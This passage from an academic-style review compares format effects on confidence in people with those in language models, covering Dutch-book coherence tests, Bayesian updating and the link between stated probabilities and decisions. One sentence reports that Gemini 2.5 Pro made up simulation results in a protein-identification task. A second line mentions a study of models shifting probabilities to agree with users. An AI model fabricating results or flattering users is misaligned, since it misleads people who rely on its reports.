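*The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) describes the naive sampling model more fully. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to estimates, probabilities, intervals, choices, confidence in choices and response times. In its example, a person glimpses a cloud of 24 dots. The mind has a probability distribution over the number of dots but can't read it directly, and can only generate guesses from it. More probable numbers come up more often, and each guess tends to be close to the one before.

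Suppose a person's first five guesses are 23, 22, 24, 27 and 26. The table shows what they would answer in three formats.

| Request | How the model answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dots | The latest guess | 26 |
| Probability of more than 25 dots | The share of guesses above 25, pulled towards 50% | 43% |
| 60% interval | The second-lowest guess to the second-highest | 23 to 26 |

The pull towards 50% comes from adding one imaginary guess on each side, which turns 2/5 into 3/7. This sensibly prevents anyone from being 100% certain after a single guess. The interval has no such correction. Even if the guesses were independent, the true number would be equally likely to land in any of the six gaps below, between and above them. The interval covers only two of those gaps, so it would contain the true number a third of the time instead of 60%. For choices, the person keeps guessing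 until one side leads by a set margin, so harder choices tend to take longer and end with less confidence.

The model also explains an effect of wording. When researchers ask for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, answers lean towards 1/2. When they ask for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, answers lean towards 1/7. Zhu and colleagues propose that the second wording makes people think of seven options rather than two. If one of five guesses is Sunday, adding an imaginary guess for each option gives a probability of 2/7 (29%) with two options and 2/12 (17%) with seven.

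If the theory is right, a person has a single distribution of belief, which their answers in every format reflect imperfectly. But the evidence for the theory is mostly qualitative. Zhu and colleagues aimed to reproduce the direction of many known effects, not their exact sizes. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, provide software for comparing such models with data from individual people. In their example, people make up random heights, and the method of generating guesses that best fits the data is not the one in Zhu and colleagues' model. The general idea that people answer from a few samples therefore has more support than any specific version of it.

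### Confidence in each answer and the number correct

Asking people how many questions they got right, instead of how likely each answer is to be right, can make their overconfidence disappear. In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991), 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 questions with two options each. They rated their confidence in each answer and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many of those 50 they had got right. Fifty of the questions came from an earlier study of general knowledge, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and covered every pairing of 25 randomly chosen cities.

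On the general-knowledge questions, the students' average confidence was 66.7% and their accuracy was 52.9%, but they underestimated the number they got right by only about one out of 50. On the city questions, their average confidence of 70.8% nearly matched their accuracy of 71.7%, but they underestimated the number they got right by about nine out of 50.

A second experiment with 97 new students gave similar results. These are the averages for the students who estimated their score after every 50 questions.

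| Questions | Confidence in each answer | Answers correct | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 71.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% |
| Pairs of cities | 79.2% | 74.5% | 63.5% |

The students' average confidence in their answers to the city questions was 79.2%, which implies about 40 correct out of 50, but on average they estimated that they had got about 32 right. GPT-4o's confidence ratings also implied more correct answers than it estimated, though the other two models tested showed little such effect.

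Gigerenzer and colleagues call the difference the confidence-frequency effect and explain it by the experiences that each question brings to mind. To compare two cities, a German student might recall that only one has a football team in the top division. Among the larger West German cities, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs, so confidence of about 91% would be reasonable. When the same student estimates how many of 50 answers were right, the student draws on experience of other quizzes, which often include deliberately misleading questions. The general-knowledge set had such questions, which would make the estimated counts accurate and the confidence too high. The cities were chosen at random, not to mislead, so the confidence was accurate and the estimated counts were too low.

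If this is correct, the two formats are not equivalent, because they prompt people to use different evidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues also tested the alternative that both answers come from a single inner confidence, which each format distorts in its own way, like the function g_f in the earlier measurement model. They varied how many questions students answered before estimating their score. If the distortions were fixed, the gap between confidence and estimated score should be the same regardless of the number of questions. But on general knowledge, the gap fell from 18.9 points after 50 questions to 6.9 after two, and on cities it fell from 15.7 to 3.3. They reason that after two questions, people can still remember how sure they were of each answer. Rounding may account for some of the change, because a score out of two can only be 0, 1 or 2.

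In the second experiment, the researchers also explicitly instructed the students that X% of the answers they rated at X% should be correct. Afterwards, 67 of the 97 students still estimated that some of the answers they had rated at 100% were wrong. Most of those the researchers interviewed said that they had been fully certain of each answer, but knew that a few would turn out wrong and couldn't tell which. They can't have had a credence of exactly 1 in every such answer, or they would have expected all of them to be right. More likely, they used "100%" as a label for any answer they saw no particular reason to doubt.

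### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Gigerenzer used these results in a broader attack on research into errors of judgement, arguing that many of the errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the confidence-frequency effect is real but does not support this conclusion. In an earlier study of students' knowledge of psychology, the students' average confidence in their answers was 81%, and they got 72% right but estimated that they had got 63% right.

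Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is that people can take an inside view, which considers the details of the case in front of them, or an outside view, which treats it as one of many similar cases and asks how those usually turn out. A student may confidently expect to finish an essay by Friday while knowing that their essays are usually late. Kahneman and Tversky note that this is close to Gigerenzer's account and say the remaining disagreement on this point is about standards. Gigerenzer held that confidence in a single answer and the long-run share of correct answers are different kinds of quantity, so a mismatch between them is not an error. Kahneman and Tversky respond that researchers usually tell participants to make the two match, and that a patient would reasonably object if operations that a surgeon called 99% certain to succeed did so only 75% of the time. The instruction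 in Gigerenzer's second experiment strengthens their case.

They also dispute that random sampling of questions removes overconfidence. Other researchers found substantial overconfidence with random pairs of items that were slightly harder than Gigerenzer's. So people may have been well calibrated on the city questions partly because those questions were fairly easy.

Kahneman and Tversky also show that frequency questions can be just as misleading as questions about probability. They described Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, to Stanford students and asked how many of 1,000 women like her were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. Some students answered both questions and others only one. The second number can't be larger than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among students who estimated both numbers, 64% respected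 this rule. But among those who estimated only one, the typical answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that people do not work out such answers from "a coherent structure of estimates or beliefs". People who see both questions can notice the conflict and correct it.

In most format experiments on language models, the model answers each version of a question in a new conversation, which resembles asking separate groups of people. The consistency of people who see both versions is therefore the wrong benchmark. A fairer comparison would give the model both versions in one conversation, or give each version to different people.

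### Words, numbers and drawn distributions

The confidence people express in words can also differ from the confidence they express in numbers for reasons other than what the words mean. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, found that verbal answers changed more than numerical ones when the situation changed, and better predicted people's preferences. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, found that context could change how certain people felt by affecting how typical an event seemed, regardless of how common they believed it was. They suggest that two partly independent processes contribute to a feeling of certainty, one working by association and the other by rules. A person might calculate that an event has a 30% chance and still feel that it is likely because it seems typical of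 the situation. If so, verbal and numerical answers could differ because they come from different processes, and neither would clearly be the person's credence.

Other format effects seem to arise when people express their beliefs. In Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, 619 adults saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and predicted what another 100 from the same source would look like. One group drew its prediction by stacking 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Other groups answered questions in numbers, such as what the 11th and 90th values would be if the new numbers were put in order. The researchers knew the correct answers because they controlled what everyone saw.

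| Result | Drawn | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Key values exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Average error in key values | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Share of values inside 80% ranges | 82% | 48% to 65% |
| Change in key values when the same numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The usual narrow intervals disappeared when the researchers derived intervals from people's drawings. Goldstein and Rothschild think that participants remembered the numbers well but that putting their answers into words distorted them. The drawing tool might instead have compensated for poor memories, as a spelling checker does for poor spelling, but they doubt that it could have improved so many measures at once. Alternatively, seeing the columns build up may have let people reconsider the whole shape, in which case drawing helped them form a view rather than report one.

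The result counts against the simplest version of the naive sampling model. Everyone had just seen 100 values, and those who drew could reproduce the spread, so a lack of information can't explain why the stated ranges were too narrow. The model could still hold if people think of only a few numbers when asked about the 90th value. GPT-4o mini showed a similar gap, as its token probabilities gave much better intervals than the ones it wrote.

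### The parity argument

In these experiments, people's measured confidence depended on format, even though people have credences. Format dependence alone therefore doesn't prove that a language model lacks credences.

This is a good reply to the simplest form of the inference, but it has two limits. First, it doesn't show that models have credences, since varying readings can come from a thermometer, which measures something, or from a random number generator, which doesn't. Second, it shows at most that models could have the kind of credences people have. If people's credences themselves shift with the format, the comparison leaves room for shifting credences in models but doesn't support stable ones.

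One reply is that people lack precise credences too. Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion about Linda suggests this, as does the naive sampling model, in which a person may arrive at 25% from one set of four countries and 50% from another. The person's state might be better described as an imprecise or constructed credence than as a single number. A defender of parity can accept this and still argue that people and models should be treated alike. We still say that someone thinks rain is likely after learning that they would give 70% on one scale and 80% on another. If we attribute credences to people in this looser sense, we should be open to doing the same for models.

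How loose that sense can be depends on how large and erratic the shifts are. Models sometimes do much worse than anything in these human studies. For example, a Mistral model stated both 0% and 100% confidence in the same answer. However, most of the human results are averages over many people and questions, which would hide equally strange answers from individuals.

### Whether people's shifts come from one store of information

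A stronger reply is that people's shifts follow rules that trace back to a single store of information, whereas models' shifts may come from separate habits for each format. The country experiment supports the claim about people, because one store of remembered populations and a simple procedure predict which format will produce overconfidence and explain why. Goldstein and Rothschild's participants also seemed to remember far more than their stated ranges revealed.

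But researchers disagree about whether people use a single store. Zhu and colleagues derive all six kinds of response from one distribution, while Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute confidence and counts to two different sets of past experience, and Windschitl and Weber attribute feelings of certainty to two partly independent processes. If either of the last two accounts is right, people can show format dependence without a single credence behind both responses, and the human evidence no longer gives the parity argument its example of one credence producing different responses.

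Language models' shifts in confidence can be systematic too. Models prefer multiples of five and are more confident in answers presented as their own, and researchers have proposed a theory of narrow intervals in models that closely resembles naive sampling. The proposed contrast between people and language models may partly reflect how long psychologists have had to study people. It would be more convincing if a sampling model fitted to a person's answers in one format predicted that same person's answers in another, and the same method failed for language models. The human studies here mostly predict differences between group averages, which is an easier test.

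### Whether the order of questions survives

People might still differ from models in whether they rank questions by confidence in the same order across formats, which matters more than the size of the shifts. The Qwen2.5 models mostly did not keep the same order, though larger models kept a similar one when only the scale or the key word changed.

There is surprisingly little evidence on the same point in people. The closest comes from Gigerenzer and colleagues, who asked students to estimate what percentage of their answers were right at each level of confidence. The estimates rose steadily, from 49.8% for answers rated at 50% to 93.0% for answers rated at 100%. The true percentages also rose at every step, from 56.3% to 88.8%. But these figures group thousands of answers by confidence level, so they don't show whether two particular questions would keep their order. The students could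 also see the confidence scale while making the estimates, which made a rising series almost inevitable.

People's answers can be inconsistent even within one format. In Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, people gave seven values that should have increased from the smallest ball to the largest. The questions appeared in that order on the page, but about 60% of people gave at least one value lower than the one before it. Confusion may explain many of these reversals, since the participants were online workers answering an unfamiliar sort of question, but it may also explain many of the reversals in small language models.

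The naive sampling model also implies that the order in which people rank intervals by confidence could be unstable. Suppose someone assesses a long list of intervals whose true chances of containing the answer average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and recalls four random examples for each. The true chances have a variance of 0.04, and the random choice of examples adds about 0.05 on average. If the person went through the list twice with fresh examples each time, the two sets of answers would have a correlation of only about 0.43. That is below the 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues required of their models, even though the person used the same store of facts and the same format both times.

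To find out whether people do better than models, researchers would need to give each person the number, label and choice versions of the same questions, and repeat each version in slightly different words to measure its reliability. They could then compare each person's rank correlations with those of a model given the same questions.

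## Tests of whether stated probabilities fit together

Most experiments on format ask about one proposition in several ways. Researchers can also keep the format the same and ask about several related propositions, to test whether the stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, if a model gives a 70% chance that the Corinth Canal opened before 1900, it should give a 30% chance that it opened in 1900 or later. These tests need no answer key, because they compare a model's answers only with each other, and no conversion between scales, because the format stays the same.

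### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those prices that guarantees the person a loss. De Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar use this theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to test forecasts of stock returns. In their worked example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

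To profit from this, a bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the purchased tickets pays a third, which covers what the bettor owes on the ticket sold. If the return falls outside the wide range, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in both cases.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1. This measure also equals the smallest amount by which each probability must be free to move for the whole set to become coherent. Here, raising the two narrow probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount closes the gap. Because the second definition doesn't involve betting, the test doesn't depend on whether the model would accept the bets. A link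 between belief and betting matters only for the further claim that credences ought to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that this claim assumes such a link.

The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the three probabilities in the example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model therefore probably counted how many past returns fell in each range and miscounted at least once. If so, this Dutch book comes from a counting error rather than conflicting opinions about the stock.

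### Stock forecasts from 15 models

The full study covers 15 models and 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date, with 365,100 elicitations. The main test divided the next day's return into four ranges, and the models answered questions about all 14 events that can be built from those ranges, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". Each question had its own conversation.

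GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994, so making its answers coherent would typically require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points.

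Incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while their average squared error varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The errors may be this similar partly because daily returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster could not do much better. More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the request for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

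| Change to the request | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| List how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those frequencies, then use its judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
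| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost none left |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, up to about tenfold |

The counting instruction raised incoherence, which is surprising because correct frequencies are always coherent. The increase must come from miscounting or from adjustments that the model made differently in each conversation. Questions that linked two stocks or two days also raised incoherence, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

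The irrelevant notes bear most directly on stability. They included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Incoherence can rise only if some of the stated probabilities change, so these notes changed the model's forecasts without giving it any evidence about the stock. A few other notes are less clearly irrelevant, since a user who feels optimistic about a stock might know something about it. Even then, a coherent forecaster would adjust all 14 probabilities together.

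### Identical answers and random noise

A model's stated probabilities might be incoherent because it reports coherent credences with random error. Andrews and Sarkar tested this by asking GPT-OSS-120B every question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical all five times. Random error would have made the answers differ more often. Averaging five answers would have cut independent errors by more than half, but it reduced the incoherence only modestly.

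This rules out sampling randomness as the main cause in GPT-OSS-120B, but it doesn't rule out errors that depend on a question's exact wording, which researchers can detect only by rewording the question.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven recent models. In one type of problem, a model reads reports about a claim, along with the sources' track records, and judges whether the claim is true. It also gives the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of the claim if that source is careful and if it is careless. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation. Suppose the model answers 60%, 90% and 50%. By the law of total probability, its probability for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%.

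Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. For some problems, the models answered every question in three wordings. The rewording noise is the variation between wordings, and the persistent gap is the part of the gap that stays the same across them, after correcting for the noise left in the average.

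| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The average gap comes from more problems than the other two columns and uses a different kind of average, so it is best to compare models within a column. The average gap is less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

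Claude Opus 5.5's answers changed with the wording but averaged out to coherent probabilities, as expected from a single coherent credence reported with random error. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers changed somewhat more and remained incoherent on average. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini but a much smaller persistent gap, so its incoherence seems to be mostly noise. These estimates are rough. The persistent gap was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and GLM's range of plausible values overlaps with Gemini's.

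The persistent gaps mostly differed in size and direction from problem to problem. They were small in the synthetic problems where the prompt gave every number. They were largest for Gemini and Haiku where a claim had several linked parts and the prompt described the evidence in words. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps, either between models or when one model answered the same question in different wordings. But within every model, larger gaps were associated with less accurate direct answers. Some of that association is unavoidable, because when two estimates of one probability disagree, at least one must be wrong.

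### What coherence leaves open

A credence can be stable without being consistent with other credences. A model could give 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 for the three stock ranges every time, in every format, and each credence would be stable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly says that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. In a comparison that Jhang cites from related work, 58.5% of human judgements broke the rules of probability, against 18.8% of GPT-5's.

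Coherence also doesn't show that a model has an opinion. A model that gives 50% to every statement is coherent over any statement and its opposite, since the two add up to 100%, but its answers carry no information. Asking more questions can reveal that it is incoherent. Four non-overlapping ranges at 50% each add up to 200%, and on the 14 stock questions this model would have an incoherence score of 0.25, not far above Mistral Small's 0.1994. But no set of questions can reveal incoherence in a model that is certain of one outcome and answers everything accordingly. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

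They also caution that this kind of coherence, unlike Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion, is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. *BASIL* (2025), which studies how models change their probabilities to agree with users, also does not assume that the probabilities it collects match internal states.

### One conversation or several

Models are much more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film will reach certain review scores. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, a Dutch book existed in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4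 31B.

The researchers suggest that the models know the rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations. This is close to saying that the models lack stable credences, but the results don't establish it. The rate measures how often a Dutch book exists, regardless of how large the profit would be. A model with one fixed credence and a little random error would often give answers such as 61% for an event and 41% for its opposite in separate conversations, which is enough for a Dutch book.

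Coherence within a conversation is not strong evidence that a model has a credence, because the model can choose each new probability to fit those it has already given. Suppose a model gives 60% to whichever of two opposite outcomes the researcher mentions first and 40% to the other. Its two probabilities add up to 100% in every conversation, but its probability for a given outcome depends on the order of the questions. Asking in each order in separate conversations would reveal this.

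### Incoherent answers from coherent credences

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave an early account of how coherent underlying probabilities could produce incoherent answers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and about combinations of each pair. The answers broke the laws of probability in the same pattern as people's answers. The larger models made smaller errors.

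Zhu and Griffiths link this pattern to the Bayesian Sampler, a forerunner of Zhu and colleagues' model of human judgement with the same pull towards 50%. For an underlying probability θ, N samples and β imaginary samples on each side, the average answer is:

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

Suppose the underlying probabilities of two exclusive events are 0.40 and 0.38, so the probability that one or the other happens is 0.78. With N = 5 and β = 1, the average answers are 0.43, 0.41 and 0.70. The first two add up to 0.84, not 0.70, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. If a language model works in a similar way, incoherent answers don't show that its credences are incoherent or that it has none.

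The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the resemblance suggests. As Zhu and Griffiths note, a respondent who always said 50% would produce much the same pattern of errors. They also found that repeated answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts, but answers near 0% or 100% have less room to vary anyway. In the stock example, the probability given for the wide range is higher than the sum of the probabilities given for its parts. This error goes the other way, so a miscount can explain it but a pull towards 50% can't.

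### Changing probabilities as evidence arrives

Coherence can also apply to how probabilities change. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the canal opened before 1900, which is odds of 3 to 2, and then reads a document that is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds should become 3 to 1, or 75%. David Lewis extended the Dutch book argument to updating, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), someone who doesn't update by Bayes' rule makes three bets at different times and loses two cents whatever happens.

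In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The result of an update therefore depends on the procedure as well as the evidence, much as stated confidence depends on the question format.

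The rules of thumb often produced better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. If a model's estimates of how likely a symptom is under each of two diseases are wrong, multiplying them correctly will still give a poor diagnosis. The better results from rules of thumb suggest that a model can contain information that is missing from the separate probabilities it supplies for the calculation.

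Other studies also find that models start from poor probabilities but update them in an orderly way. Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models a series of flips of a biased coin and traced most of the models' errors to poor initial probabilities (*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*). Zhang (2025) found that models give too little weight to older evidence, but do so systematically (*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*). Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models that had not yet been trained as assistants and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following Bayes' rule (*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*).

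Reasoning helps a lot when the prompt supplies all the numbers. Filbry and colleagues had models identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments with known probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones. With reasoning, recent models were almost exactly right in the simple version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results. When the researchers let it run code, it matched the ideal reasoner. These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule, but a model can work through such a calculation without already having an opinion about the proteins.

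### Whether different measures respond to evidence alike

If stated confidence, token probability and sampling agreement all reflect one credence, relevant evidence should move them in the same direction, even if they start at different levels. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured all three in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o while changing a passage in the prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's average confidence in its answers to science questions.

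| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Token probability | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 62.1% | 87.2% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 79.9% | 96.8% |
| Reaches the right answer by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| Contradicts the right answer | 87.5% | 65.3% | 87.1% |
| Belongs to a different question | 86.1% | 56.5% | 85.2% |

Supporting passages raised all three measures for both models on all three sets of questions. But an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence by 6.4 points, about as much as a supporting one raised it. This is partly because stated confidence started at 92.5% and had little room to rise. Sampling agreement behaved more as a measure of uncertainty about the question should, rising by 9.6 points with a supporting passage and falling by only 2.0 with an irrelevant one.

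The results for contradicting passages are hard to interpret because the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that accepts a false passage and changes its answer has no reason to become less confident. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models lack justified belief in the Bayesian sense, but they note that there are other theories of knowledge and that their results don't settle whether models have beliefs.

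The passages based on guesses produced the clearest disagreement between measures of confidence. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, they lowered average stated confidence while raising both token probability and sampling agreement. If a model's credence in a fixed answer rose, its stated confidence could not fall under any reporting rule that preserves the order of credences.

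However, the answers were not fixed, so the averages partly concern different answers. When GPT-4o also stated its confidence, it got 88% of the science questions right with these passages, up from 73% without a passage. Token probability may also have risen because the passage contained the words of the answer, while stated confidence may have fallen because the passage described its source as unreliable. Researchers could separate these effects by fixing the answer in advance and adding a passage that mentions it without giving any reason to think it is right. If only token probability then rose, the increase would reflect repetition of the words rather than a higher credence.

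## Tests of whether stated confidence matches decisions

Credences should guide choices as well as fit together, as when someone who is 90% sure it will rain takes an umbrella. Researchers can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision that depends on it in another, then check whether a single credence could explain both answers. The small Qwen2.5 models did badly on a simple version of this test, passing on many answers they had rated at 90 or higher. Some recent large models do much better, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence.

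### One belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments). Each model responded to 16 prompts per case. These are the kidney disease versions of the prompts.

| Number of prompts | What the model gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number from 0 to 1 | The probability that the patient has the disease |
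| 2 | One of five options | A phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a range of probabilities |
| 1 | A plain decision | Whether to screen the patient |
| 4 | A decision with a threshold | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| 4 | A decision with stated costs | Screen or not, if missing a case costs four times as much as a needless screening |
| 4 | A bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

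The three examples with thresholds, costs and bets are equivalent because each favours action when the probability of disease is above 20%. The other versions are matched in the same way, with cutoffs of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single latent variable, z, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. For each yes-or-no decision j, the probability that the model acts depends on z as follows:

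log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

The slope β_j is always positive, so a stronger belief makes the model more likely to act. Together, α_j and β_j set a threshold at which the model acts half the time. If the threshold is 0.2 and β_j is 4, the model screens about 4% of patients when z is 0.1 and 90% of them when z is 0.3.

The stated number follows a Beta distribution, which describes random values between 0 and 1. Its average is z, and a precision parameter, φ, controls its spread. If z is 0.2 and φ is 15, the stated numbers average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. These formulas are a specific version of the earlier measurement model, with z as the credence.

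Smolin and Wilder then tested the fitted formulas on cases they had held back. They inferred z from the three reports of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second latent variable or more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

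The stated number was also a good measure of z. For the best models, it alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses combined.

### A common order or equal numbers

A high concordance shows that the responses put cases in a similar order, but they may still express different probabilities, because each decision has its own fitted threshold. Suppose a model accepts a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 only when z is above 0.6, although the bet is worth taking above one third. The fitted threshold for that bet will be 0.6, and it could predict the model's decisions perfectly. Yet when the model states 50%, it would turn down the bet, which at that probability earns half a point on average.

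Smolin and Wilder checked this by comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values. The thresholds of the other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, depended on the framing. Weaker models often took a bet only at a higher level of belief than they required for an equivalent decision with a stated threshold or stated costs. Such framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder add that caution about bets could be risk aversion rather than a mistake.

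In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all three framings and built the instructed threshold into the formula. They fitted the formula to two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also predicted decisions in a new domain, and in a new framing and domain at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. If a model had a separate habit for each framing, the predictions would probably be less accurate. The shared α still allows a constant gap between the stated numbers and all the decisions, so the comparison of thresholds is better evidence that the numbers match the decisions.

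The results could also arise if each response depended directly on features of the case, with no shared belief behind the responses. In one example, the profile describes a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure. A model could have 16 separate habits, each reacting to age, diabetes and blood pressure, that would put patients in a similar order. Adding a second latent variable didn't help, so the habits would have to give the features nearly the same relative weights. That is plausible for kidney disease, where the main risk factors are well known, but less so for a long Werewolf transcript. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a model's stated probability predicts its decisions better than the features of the case do.

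Reasoning may also make the formats more alike than they seem. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. A model offered a bet could write that the patient has about a 15% chance of disease, work out that the bet is worth taking only if the chance is at least 20%, and decline. Its decision would then depend on a number it had just written, much as its answer to the number prompt does. This would still be a sensible way to use a credence, but agreement reached this way would be weak evidence about whether the formats agree when a model answers immediately.

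The study leaves out three formats that have caused problems elsewhere: intervals, frequencies and sampling agreement. Its instructed thresholds go no higher than one third, so models with credences of 0.5 and 0.95 should both accept all the bets, and the bets can't distinguish between them. The prompts also supplied most of the relevant evidence, so the agreement between stated confidence and decisions may not carry over to facts that a model has to recall.

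### Whether the model or the instance holds the credence

Smolin and Wilder's reasoning experiment helps rule out the explanation based on case features. They had a model write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking it for a number. They then ran the model five more times from each passage and asked for a probability. They tested only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 this way.

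About half the variance in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the reasoning passages. If the standard deviation for a case is 10 points, two answers that follow the same passage typically differ by about 10 points, and two that follow different passages by about 14.

The researchers also generated 20 passages for each case and collected all 16 responses after each passage. Responses from one passage usually predicted the other responses from that passage better than responses from a different passage did. The case was the same, so its features can't explain the difference. Something in the reasoning moved several kinds of response together, as a credence would, but it may simply be the text. If a passage ends by calling a player suspicious, every later response can draw on that sentence.

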